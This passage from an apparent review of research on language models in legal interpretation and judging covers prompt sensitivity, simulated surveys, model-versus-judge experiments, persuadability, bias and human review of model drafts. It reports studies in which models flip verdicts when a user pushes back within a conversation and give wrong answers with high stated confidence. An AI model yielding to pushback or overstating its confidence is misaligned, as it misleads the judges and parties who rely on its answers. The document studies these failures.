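
About 95 percent of the time, the "yes" rate will fall between roughly 54 and 86 percent. With 3,000 runs, the margin of error shrinks from 16 percentage points to less than 2.

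Now her clerk rewords the question as "Would people normally describe a bicycle as a vehicle?" and the model's chance of answering "yes" falls to 40 percent. If he also runs his version 3,000 times, he will get a figure within 2 points of 40. The judge and the clerk then have two precise results that support opposite answers. The extra runs reduced the random error in each figure but not the 30-point gap between them.

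A judge could average the model's answers over several wordings of the question. If five wordings produced "yes" rates of 70, 40, 65, 55 and 30 percent, the average would be 52 percent, a bare majority for "yes." Without the judge's original wording, which produced the 70, the average would be 47.5 percent, a majority for "no." There is no official list of wordings, so whoever writes the list affects the result. The spread is more useful than the average, because a range from 30 to 70 percent is a good reason not to rely on this model for this word.

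### Newer models

Most of these figures come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced. An early sign of improvement came from o1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tried it on 50 of their questions and found it unstable on 14, or 28 percent, give or take 12 points. o1 was probably more stable than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1, which should make answers vary more.

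In 2026 Petersen and colleagues ran a follow-up to the insurance study with new human answers and GPT-5. Purushothama and colleagues report that in this follow-up, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes of wording, but its answers still correlated poorly with people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which sums up this line of research, gives a slightly more favorable account. It reports that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones and correlate with human judgments to some degree, but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 is no longer current, and prompt sensitivity may well have fallen further since.

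More reasoning does not always help models interpret legal words, though. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* tested models on classifying clauses in employment contracts. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, scored highest, with 0.60 out of 1, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greater reasoning effort lowered scores because the models read ambiguous terms too broadly. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* also found that models answering legal questions were overconfident and sensitive to superficial formatting. A court should therefore not treat the old instability rates as current, or assume that a steadier model reads words more accurately.

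### What a stable answer measures

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) distinguish two problems in *Generative Misinterpretation*. The first, the reliability gap, concerns whether repeating a study would give the same result. A survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot would not, and they think the published experiments with models are in much the same position. The second, the epistemic gap, concerns whether the method measures the right thing. Their example is a study that asks breakfast-cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is. Even if it had an enormous sample and passed every statistical test, it would measure only what cereal buyers think.

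Waldon and colleagues' point about training data leads to the same problem, because a chatbot that imitates statements about words can give perfectly stable answers that still differ from how people use those words. Even if the imaginary model had answered "yes" 70 percent of the time under every wording, it would not follow that 70 percent of people call a bicycle a vehicle.

Researchers can test this by asking people the same questions and comparing the answers. In the insurance study, GPT-4's answers to the plain version accounted for 60 percent of the variation between items in how many people said "covered" (an R² of 0.60). The 70-billion-weight Llama model with extra training reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.5. GPT-4's yes-or-no predictions matched the majority of people on 83 percent of items, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered." The 83 percent is slightly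 inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered."

One of GPT-4's misses involved Belinda, a sculptor who filled her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her work in. The tub cracked and the paint ruined her walls. Her policy covered "escape of water" from "an internal source, such as a burst pipe or faulty appliance." GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people thought she was covered.

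Eric Martínez got a nearly identical number but drew the opposite conclusion. He used questions from decided American cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of them, and on 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority. He concluded that models can track the public's reading at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues think judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no dependable sign of when. Martínez's comparison seems more useful, because a court has to consult something and judges misread the public too. But it shows only that GPT-4 was about as good as a fallible court, well short of what Newsom hoped for.

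### Simulated surveys

Supporters have tried to close the epistemic gap by making the model imitate a survey. *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams 2024) used Tobia's survey, which had asked more than 2,800 people whether objects such as buses, bicycles and skateboards were vehicles. Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 Turbo about the same objects, running every prompt 100 times so that they could compare the spread of its replies with the spread of human opinion.

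The researchers tried four kinds of prompt, including the survey question itself and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Some failed. The best was a "belief prompt," which asks the model to estimate what people believe and reply on a rating scale. The researchers then used this prompt to see how the answers changed when they told the model which rule the word appeared in or what purpose the rule served. They are optimistic about the method, but warn that the wrong prompts produce "a form of junk science."

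In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play all 2,835 of Tobia's participants, giving each simulated person a realistic demographic profile. The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones (p = 0.915), though this does not prove that the two sets of answers are the same.

These are the best results for the supporters, but they share two weaknesses. "Vehicle" is probably the most discussed word in legal philosophy, and Tobia published his findings in 2020, so both models may have learned from them. Engel and McAdams also found the right prompt by checking it against the survey. A judge interpreting a new word like "landscaping" has no survey to check against, and would not need the model if she had one, so she has to trust that a prompt that worked for "vehicle" will work for her word. A better test would use words that people had judged only after the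 model's training ended. Petersen and colleagues at least collected new human answers, and the model's match with those was poor.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares judgments of what is reasonable on a larger scale. Making such a judgment is closer to applying a standard than to defining a word. The study put 25 questions to 500 people and to 26 models from six companies. One question was how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take, and another was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. The study asked about half the people for the reasonable amount and the other half for the ideal amount. It asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times per question, and the models answered without giving reasons.

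The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they were more uniform than people's, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The answers also favored the government and corporations, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these leanings suggestive and want more research. If further research confirms them, they are a serious problem for a method whose appeal is that it represents everyone. Because the models' answers are more uniform than people's, 20 similar answers from a model are no evidence that the public agrees.

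Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found something similar in three studies of lay judgment, on negligence, consent and contracts. The models got the direction of the effects right. In negligence cases, for example, people gave more weight to social norms than to economic considerations, and the models' answers followed the same pattern. But the models often overstated or understated the size of an effect. On this evidence, a lawyer could use a model to learn that people are more likely to call a car a vehicle than to call a bicycle one, but should be much more wary of a model's claim that 60 percent of people would include the bicycle.

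### The supporters' replies

One reply is to collect many answers and study the pattern. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) builds on Newsom's idea of a common core and proposes generating many definitions, then sorting them into categories. This could well reveal an issue the judge had missed, such as whether a restraint has to involve touching. It can't show how many people would take that view, because how often an answer appears depends on the model and the prompt. Waldon and colleagues recommend a similar but more modest use, in which the judge asks the model for arguments on both sides and evaluates them herself.

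Arbel and Hoffman also point to agreement between models. In their experiments, models from different families, with different settings and prompts, disagreed with one another much less than people did. This shows that the answers are not arbitrary. But the models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models agreed with each other far more than with the courts. Consulting a second model is most useful when it disagrees, as Bard did with ChatGPT about the trampoline, because the judge then learns that the answer depends on which product she uses.

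They next argue that people vary too. In another part of his study, Choi asked people and models questions like whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 missed that average by 19.7 points, and the worst of the three models missed it by 24.1. So a model came about as close to the average human answer as one person picked at random.

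That is a reasonable case for preferring a model to the judge's own hunch, since she is also one person and perhaps not a typical one, but it doesn't make the model a substitute for a survey. If each person misses the average by about 22 points, the average of 100 randomly chosen people will miss it by only about 2 points (22 divided by the square root of 100), because their errors largely cancel out. Asking the same model 100 times leaves most of its 20-point error in place. Disagreement among people is also part of what a survey is meant to measure, whereas a change in the model's answer when the question is reworded is an error in the model.

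Arbel and Hoffman think the realistic alternative to a model is a judge who consults a dictionary without much thought, and Tobia's findings about dictionaries give them some support. A model can at least take the whole sentence into account, and an opponent can test it with a counterexample in seconds. But a judge looking for a preferred answer has a limited number of dictionaries to choose from and an unlimited number of prompts. A dictionary entry also stays the same for the appeals court, while a model's answer may change. If a judge tries many wordings, uses several models and publishes everything, a model's answer can reasonably be treated as weak evidence alongside a dictionary entry, but the answer to a single query can't.

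In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, the linguist Stefan Gries proposes using embeddings instead of a chatbot. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent each word according to the words that appear around it in a known collection of text. A court can use them to measure how close "bicycle" is to the typical vehicle. Gries demonstrates this with web text from 2014 and American English from the 1950s. The method needs no prompt, and anyone with the same files should get the same result. It also measures usage directly, which addresses part of the epistemic gap, but the court still has to choose the collection and decide how close a word must be to count as a vehicle.

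Grimmelmann and colleagues had argued that no experiment can show whether a model's reading is correct, since nobody has access to the true legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman's strongest reply is a new experiment with a known right answer. They took real signed contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, practicing lawyers got 59 percent, and the models got 88 percent. The models also did well on more than 100 further contracts, and their predictions shifted accordingly when the researchers altered other terms in the deal.

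This is good evidence that models can find information in a contract that lawyers miss, and it largely answers the objection for that task. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and only a third from the language of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right about 60 percent of the time, which still beat every group of people. The experiment tested how well models predict what two businesses wrote in a clause, whereas Newsom asked what the public understands by "landscaping," and a survey is still the benchmark for that question.

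## Models and judges given the same case

A survey can show whether a model reads a word as the public does, but not whether it decides a case well. The natural test is to compare it with judges, but this is difficult with real cases because no two have the same facts, most settle before anyone writes an opinion, and a model may have read the outcome during training. The law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran avoided these problems by giving language models case files that other researchers had already tested on federal judges.

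### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help toward the crimes, not just the war. The judges had about an hour to read the file and either uphold or reverse the conviction.

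The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which favored upholding the conviction. Others received one that required specific direction, which favored reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist should follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's later conduct.

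In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same file to 91 students at elite American law schools. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran then gave it to GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent favors | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
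|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98 percent of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76 percent when it didn't. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The students followed the same pattern but responded more strongly to precedent. The judges, however, upheld 93 percent of convictions for the unsympathetic defendant and 56 percent for the sympathetic one, and precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. Law professors who answered a survey had expected precedent to matter more.

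Judges and GPT-4o disagreed sharply only when precedent favored upholding a sympathetic defendant's conviction. GPT-4o always upheld it, while most judges reversed it. The judges were also more willing to convict Horvat when precedent favored him, which neither law nor sympathy explains. With about eight judges per version, one judge's decision changes a percentage by about 12 points, so chance probably played a part. There is stronger evidence that precedent has a weak effect on judges. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and barely detected any effect of precedent.

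None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations, compared with 61 percent for the judges. It never discussed policy, while 63 percent of the students did, so it resembled the students more in its results than in its reasoning. Three judges gave reasons that supported the outcome they voted against, which GPT-4o never did.

The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Its decisions were also unstable. Posner and Saran had fixed the random choices in each run with a number called a seed, which should make a run repeatable, but when they reran the same 100 seeds later, 24 gave a different outcome. The overall pattern held, but an individual defendant's outcome could depend on the run.

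### Attempts to make GPT-4o judge like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried prompts that might bring GPT-4o closer to the judges. They asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so changing the precedent or the defendant made almost no difference. Next they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. It mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it, and it upheld more convictions than before. Its decisions also no longer varied with the precedent.

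Posner and Saran also had GPT-4o read *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cavers who kill and eat a companion. The story's five judges follow different legal philosophies. GPT-4o predicted that two of them would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. One of these philosophies was legal realism, which holds that morality, policy and personal reactions also influence how judges decide. As a realist, GPT-4o offered policy arguments for the result the precedent already favored.

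The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, in which Posner and Saran asked it to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. They count this result as a step toward how the judges behaved. By their description, though, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

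They attribute this rigidity to training text that mostly gives the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules. Training a model on more published opinions might not help, because the judges who responded to sympathy didn't write about it.

Posner and Saran repeated the original test 14 times with other models and settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. That count hides a change in the newest model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro. Its rates differed from the judges' by an average of 58 to 60 points across the four versions, and from the students' by 33. A machine that followed the precedent without exception would differ from the judges by:

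(60 + 83 + 0 + 88) / 4 ≈ 58 points

It would differ from the students by about 35. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to have followed the precedent almost every time, making it much more formalist than the students.

A few models, including Llama 4 Scout, did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the subtle cues, while models that could take in the full file could detect them. But they also report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

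### Which state's law?

Critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case. The case file came from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide the case.

Beatrice Parker was badly injured in a crash while riding in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. A court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. In half the versions of the case, both friends lived in Nebraska and crashed in Kansas, and in the other half they lived in Kansas and crashed in Nebraska. Rodgers later moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, so the case was heard there. The judge had to decide only whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied.

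To decide which state's law applies, Wyoming uses a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota instead uses a standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. South Dakota's highest court had twice used that standard to choose the law of the state where both parties lived, so the researchers counted that state's law as correct.

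| Court | Accident | Both lived in | Correct law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

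GPT-5 followed the law in 100 percent of its runs, and the judges in 52 percent of their cases. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges, although sympathy did affect the judges in the war-crimes appeal.

Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 where the experiment's materials came from, to check whether the experiment was in its training data. It couldn't identify the source, and several times it confidently credited the law professor Cass Sunstein.

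Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79, Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50. GPT-4.1 chose the parties' home state every time, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. If the researchers had tested only the South Dakota cases, it would have scored 100 percent. The trend in these results is toward stricter rule-following, though newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

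### Mistakes or discretion

Some of the gap between GPT-5 and the judges comes from the judges' mistakes. In South Dakota, 26 judges didn't give the expected answer, and 14 of them wrote that Parker and Rodgers lived in different states. That was true by the time of the lawsuit, but the standard depends on where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions, and GPT-5 never made it.

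Other departures look deliberate. The law called for the cap in 46 percent of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31 percent. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Two of the Wyoming judges avoided the cap openly by invoking a public policy exception to the accident rule. Many judges dislike such caps. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, and the Kansas court struck down this one in 2019, shortly after the experiment. But the sample is too small to show that this dislike explains the results.

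Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer. A judge must weigh several connections, including the place of injury, and under the standard the shared home state only "would seem" likely to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because Parker was treated there and Rodgers rented the car there. In a summary of *Law Matters*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges applying the standard tended to choose the law of the accident state, as the Wyoming rule would have required. If the standard allows this, the South Dakota figures overstate the judges' errors, and the Wyoming figures are the better test. Ten of the 13 judges given the Wyoming rule followed it, and two of the other three gave a legal reason for not doing so.

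The war-crimes results are harder to defend as discretion. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could reject it. A judge might also think that remorse is some evidence of what the defendant had intended, but none of the judges wrote this. The losing side can challenge an exception on appeal when a judge openly invokes it, but can't challenge the influence of remorse on a judge who writes only about precedent.

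Posner and Saran take it as a clue in the judges' favor that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, since few people would rather have students on the bench. But students may be worse judges for reasons this file doesn't test, such as inexperience with witnesses, and still be good at following a precedent. The argument also fits newer models poorly, since Gemini 3 Pro's decisions were far from the students' too.

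The same disagreement arises over bail. Posner and Saran discuss a study of New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant might flee. A prediction program given the same information could have reduced jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. The program did better partly because many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. A formalist would say these judges disobeyed the statute, while a realist would say they corrected one that was too narrow. The experiments can measure how often judges depart from a rule, but not whether judges should remain free to do so.

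### Fairness, consistency and bias

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between legal rules and justice more directly. In six experiments with short written scenarios and about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

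Suppose the cyclist in the park had ridden in to help an injured child. Many people would accept that she broke the rule but still look for a way to let her off. A model would tend to fine or excuse her depending on its instructions, so whoever writes the instructions makes much of the decision in advance. Katz and Zamir found that prompts about sympathy, or requests to predict what judges would do, made the models somewhat less formalist, though the models remained far more rigid than people.

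The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. This is mostly an advantage, since two people with the same case should get the same result. But if every court used the same model, its mistakes would be the same everywhere, and appeal courts would see fewer competing answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentences. Every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The study treats this as evidence of accuracy, but it is better evidence of consistency, because a program that always returned the average sentence would score perfectly even if that average was too harsh.

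Models are less consistent when they choose an amount of money. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, ran several scenarios ten times each on five models. In a discrimination case against an employer, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

Liu was mainly interested in whether victimhood or prestige affected the models' answers:

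- **Company prestige.** The models awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one. The human benchmark was 3 times.
- **Expert credentials.** Models rated a death sentence slightly more likely when the expert witness came from Ohio State and not Yale. The difference was 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points for people.
- **Occupation.** DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more than a receptionist who did the same. Other models showed small differences in both directions.
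- **Victims.** People rate someone's moral character about half a point higher, on a nine-point scale, after learning that a classmate broke her iPad. The models raised it by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

People often think less of a sexual assault victim who at first consented to intimacy, and Liu also tested whether models' ratings show the same pattern. Only two models answered both versions of the question. Both gave the maximum score each time, so the scale may have hidden a difference. The human figures come from earlier experiments with different wording, so small gaps between models and people are hard to interpret. On this evidence, credentials influenced the models less than they influence people, but the models were not free of bias.

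### The pull of the better advocate

The briefs in Posner and Saran's files were about equally good, so their experiments don't show what happens when one side has a better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this question in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*. Legal Futures reported on their experiment in June 2026 under the headline *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*.

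They took 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of varying skill acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups acted as judges, including two of the advocates and several models tested with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random over 24,000 trials, so an advocate should win about half the time if the quality of the argument makes no difference. They measured persuadability as:

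|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, which is how far its win rate is from 50 percent.

Every judge could be persuaded to some degree. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. When the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were judging, its win rate was in the lower part of that range, at 66 to 79 percent.

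A low score can also mean that the judge can't distinguish a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it changed its verdict in 58 percent of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two arguments. The large commercial models changed theirs in 11 to 18 percent. Some of these changes are ordinary instability, but most models varied less when they decided the same cases repeatedly without any arguments.

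The experiment does not establish that the models are *too* persuadable. A judge should respond to a better argument, and part of the effect came from legal content. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments that real lawyers had made in the case, it beat a copy of itself that lacked them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that nobody has run the test on human judges. He worries that a persuadable model would favor whoever can afford the best advocate. The order effect is harder to excuse, because the order of the briefs has nothing to do with the merits.

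In another version, the researchers gave the models an argument for one side only. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its original answer in 11 percent of trials when it was given the case in a new conversation along with the opposing argument. When the conversation also included its original answer and the argument came as the user's reply, it changed its answer in 55 percent. A chatbot may therefore accept an argument in a judge's reply that it would have rejected in her first question.

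### What a written case file leaves out

In the park case, the court first had to find out whether the woman rode the bicycle or pushed it. All the experiments with full case files start after the facts have been settled. The war-crimes file contained agreed facts, and the car accident file contained another judge's findings, so nobody had to decide which witness was lying or notice that a document was missing.

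GPT-5 also didn't have to do the legal research, because the accident file included the full text of every case and statute that the parties cited. It had little reason to invent one, so the fact that it didn't is little evidence of how it would do if it had to find the law itself. Judge Rodriguez's drafting trial, though it used an older model, shows how much harder it can be to work from a real court record.

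The judges also had no clerks, no colleagues to consult and no real person waiting for the result. Holste and Spamann (2023) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to tell us much about real courts. They note that even those experiments find the effect of law "puzzlingly weak." Judges may care less about the law than they claim, or an hour alone with an invented file may be a poor way to measure the law's effect on them. In a real case, the losing side's lawyer would probably have pointed out where Rodgers lived at the time of the accident, and the judge could have corrected the mistake before it cost anyone $500,000.

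## Judges and reviewers working with a model

Most proposals rely on a person to review the model's output, but the experiments in which a model decides alone leave that person out. Newsom would have a judge read the chatbot's definition before using it, and a human arbitrator reads the AI arbitrator's draft before issuing an award. This review protects the parties only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong.

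### How a reviewer misses an error

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on false output from the model. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish case in which an enforcement office relied on a model's rent calculation instead of undisputed documents. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the model's output left something out, as when the judge never learns of the city's exception for bicycles. She would find the exception only by repeating the research the model was supposed to save her.

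Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the model. Suppose a model's draft awards an injured pedestrian $80,000. The judge thinks this is too much and cuts it to $60,000, but without the draft she would have settled on $40,000. She can sincerely say that she used her own judgment, yet the draft cost the defendant $20,000. A court that counts how often judges alter drafts will miss this influence. Drafts also frame a case. If the draft discusses only the size of the award, the judge may not ask whether the defendant was liable. *AI-Assisted Judging* (Sivri, 2025) lists this framing effect alongside anchoring and automation bias.

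Time pressure makes this worse, because a busy reader can skip the checking without anyone noticing. She also can't tell from the look of the draft where to check. An unsure clerk may leave a note in the margin, but a model's paragraph can look equally finished whether it is right or wrong. Asking the model how confident it is may not help. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave a wrong verdict while rating their confidence at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7 percent for Meta AI, 15 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that had since been amended.

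### When review adds errors

Reviewers also make mistakes, so review can leave a court with more wrong judgments. Suppose a model drafts 100 judgments and gets 5 wrong. A reviewer catches 30 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 3.5. She also wrongly changes 2 percent of the 95 correct drafts, which adds 1.9. The court ends up with 5.4 wrong judgments, compared with 5 without review. If she catches 90 percent of the errors and still wrongly changes 2 percent of the correct drafts, 2.4 wrong judgments remain.

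In general, if the model makes *e* errors in 100 drafts, the reviewer catches a share *c* of them and spoils a share *w* of the correct drafts, the number of errors left is:

e(1 − c) + (100 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (100 − *e*)*w*. With 5 errors in 100 drafts and a 2 percent chance of spoiling a correct draft, the reviewer has to catch more than 38 percent of the errors to reduce the total. The table shows what happens with better and worse models.

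| Errors in 100 drafts | Left if the reviewer catches 30% | Left if she catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The weak reviewer reduces errors with the worst model and adds them with the other two. Even the strong reviewer doubles the number of errors with the best model, because there is only one error to catch and 99 correct drafts she could wrongly change. Her catch rate would probably fall too, since it is hard to stay alert for a mistake that occurs once in a hundred cases. So as models improve, reviewers have to become more careful about what they change.

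The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A reviewer who corrects one draft ruling that would wrongly evict a family may be worth having even if she introduces errors into two minor rulings about costs. But a court can't make that argument without knowing roughly which errors its reviewers catch and which they introduce.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff when the defendant never responds. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 percent of defendants respond, so the court's staff usually have to find any defects in the claim themselves. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements.

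In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. They also found that 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. The sample included 92 cases chosen from all requests for judgment. The court had rejected none of these, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

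The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant, which runs on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it retrieves pages from the case file and extracts the relevant quotes and tables. The program then checks that each passage appears in the file and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and links its explanation to the passages. Earlier research had found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while explanations that help people check the evidence can reduce this effect.

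In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers scored the answers against the majority view of three trained research assistants for each case.

Students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and took 26 percent less time per requirement. The table shows the accuracy of both groups and of the assistant alone.

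| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
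| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, the students scored about 88 percent alone, the assistant 93 percent, and the two together 94 percent. So most of the improvement came from the assistant. On balance, the students' review removed about one in seven of the assistant's errors, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this gain statistically significant. On the final requirement, review made the results slightly worse, as in the invented example.

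The students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. But across the requirements, they accepted some on cases that the unaided students had judged correctly, which is good evidence of automation bias. They made few such errors, and the correct recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt.

A debtor most needs the reviewer to catch defective claims. In 11 reviews per group of cases that should have failed outright, the unaided students caught eight and the aided students nine. The gain was larger for claims that asked for too much money, where the aided students caught 17 of 18 and the unaided students 11. Both groups caught only half of the gaps in the chain of owners. Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms about valid claims, which saves the court time but doesn't protect debtors.

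The design prevents omissions better than a free-form draft would, because the assistant has to address every requirement on the list, including the time limit. But it won't raise a defect that isn't on the list. The unaided students had the same list, which the court's standard procedure does not provide. This may be one reason they rejected more bad claims than the court had, and the court could adopt the list without the model.

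Students who have used a tool for one evening may also check it more carefully than staff who have used it for months. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether people keep opening the citations.

### Help that points to the text

Another experiment suggests that the form of a model's help matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 students from nine American law schools read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence summary written by a model, some saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced that summary, some saw both, and some saw neither.

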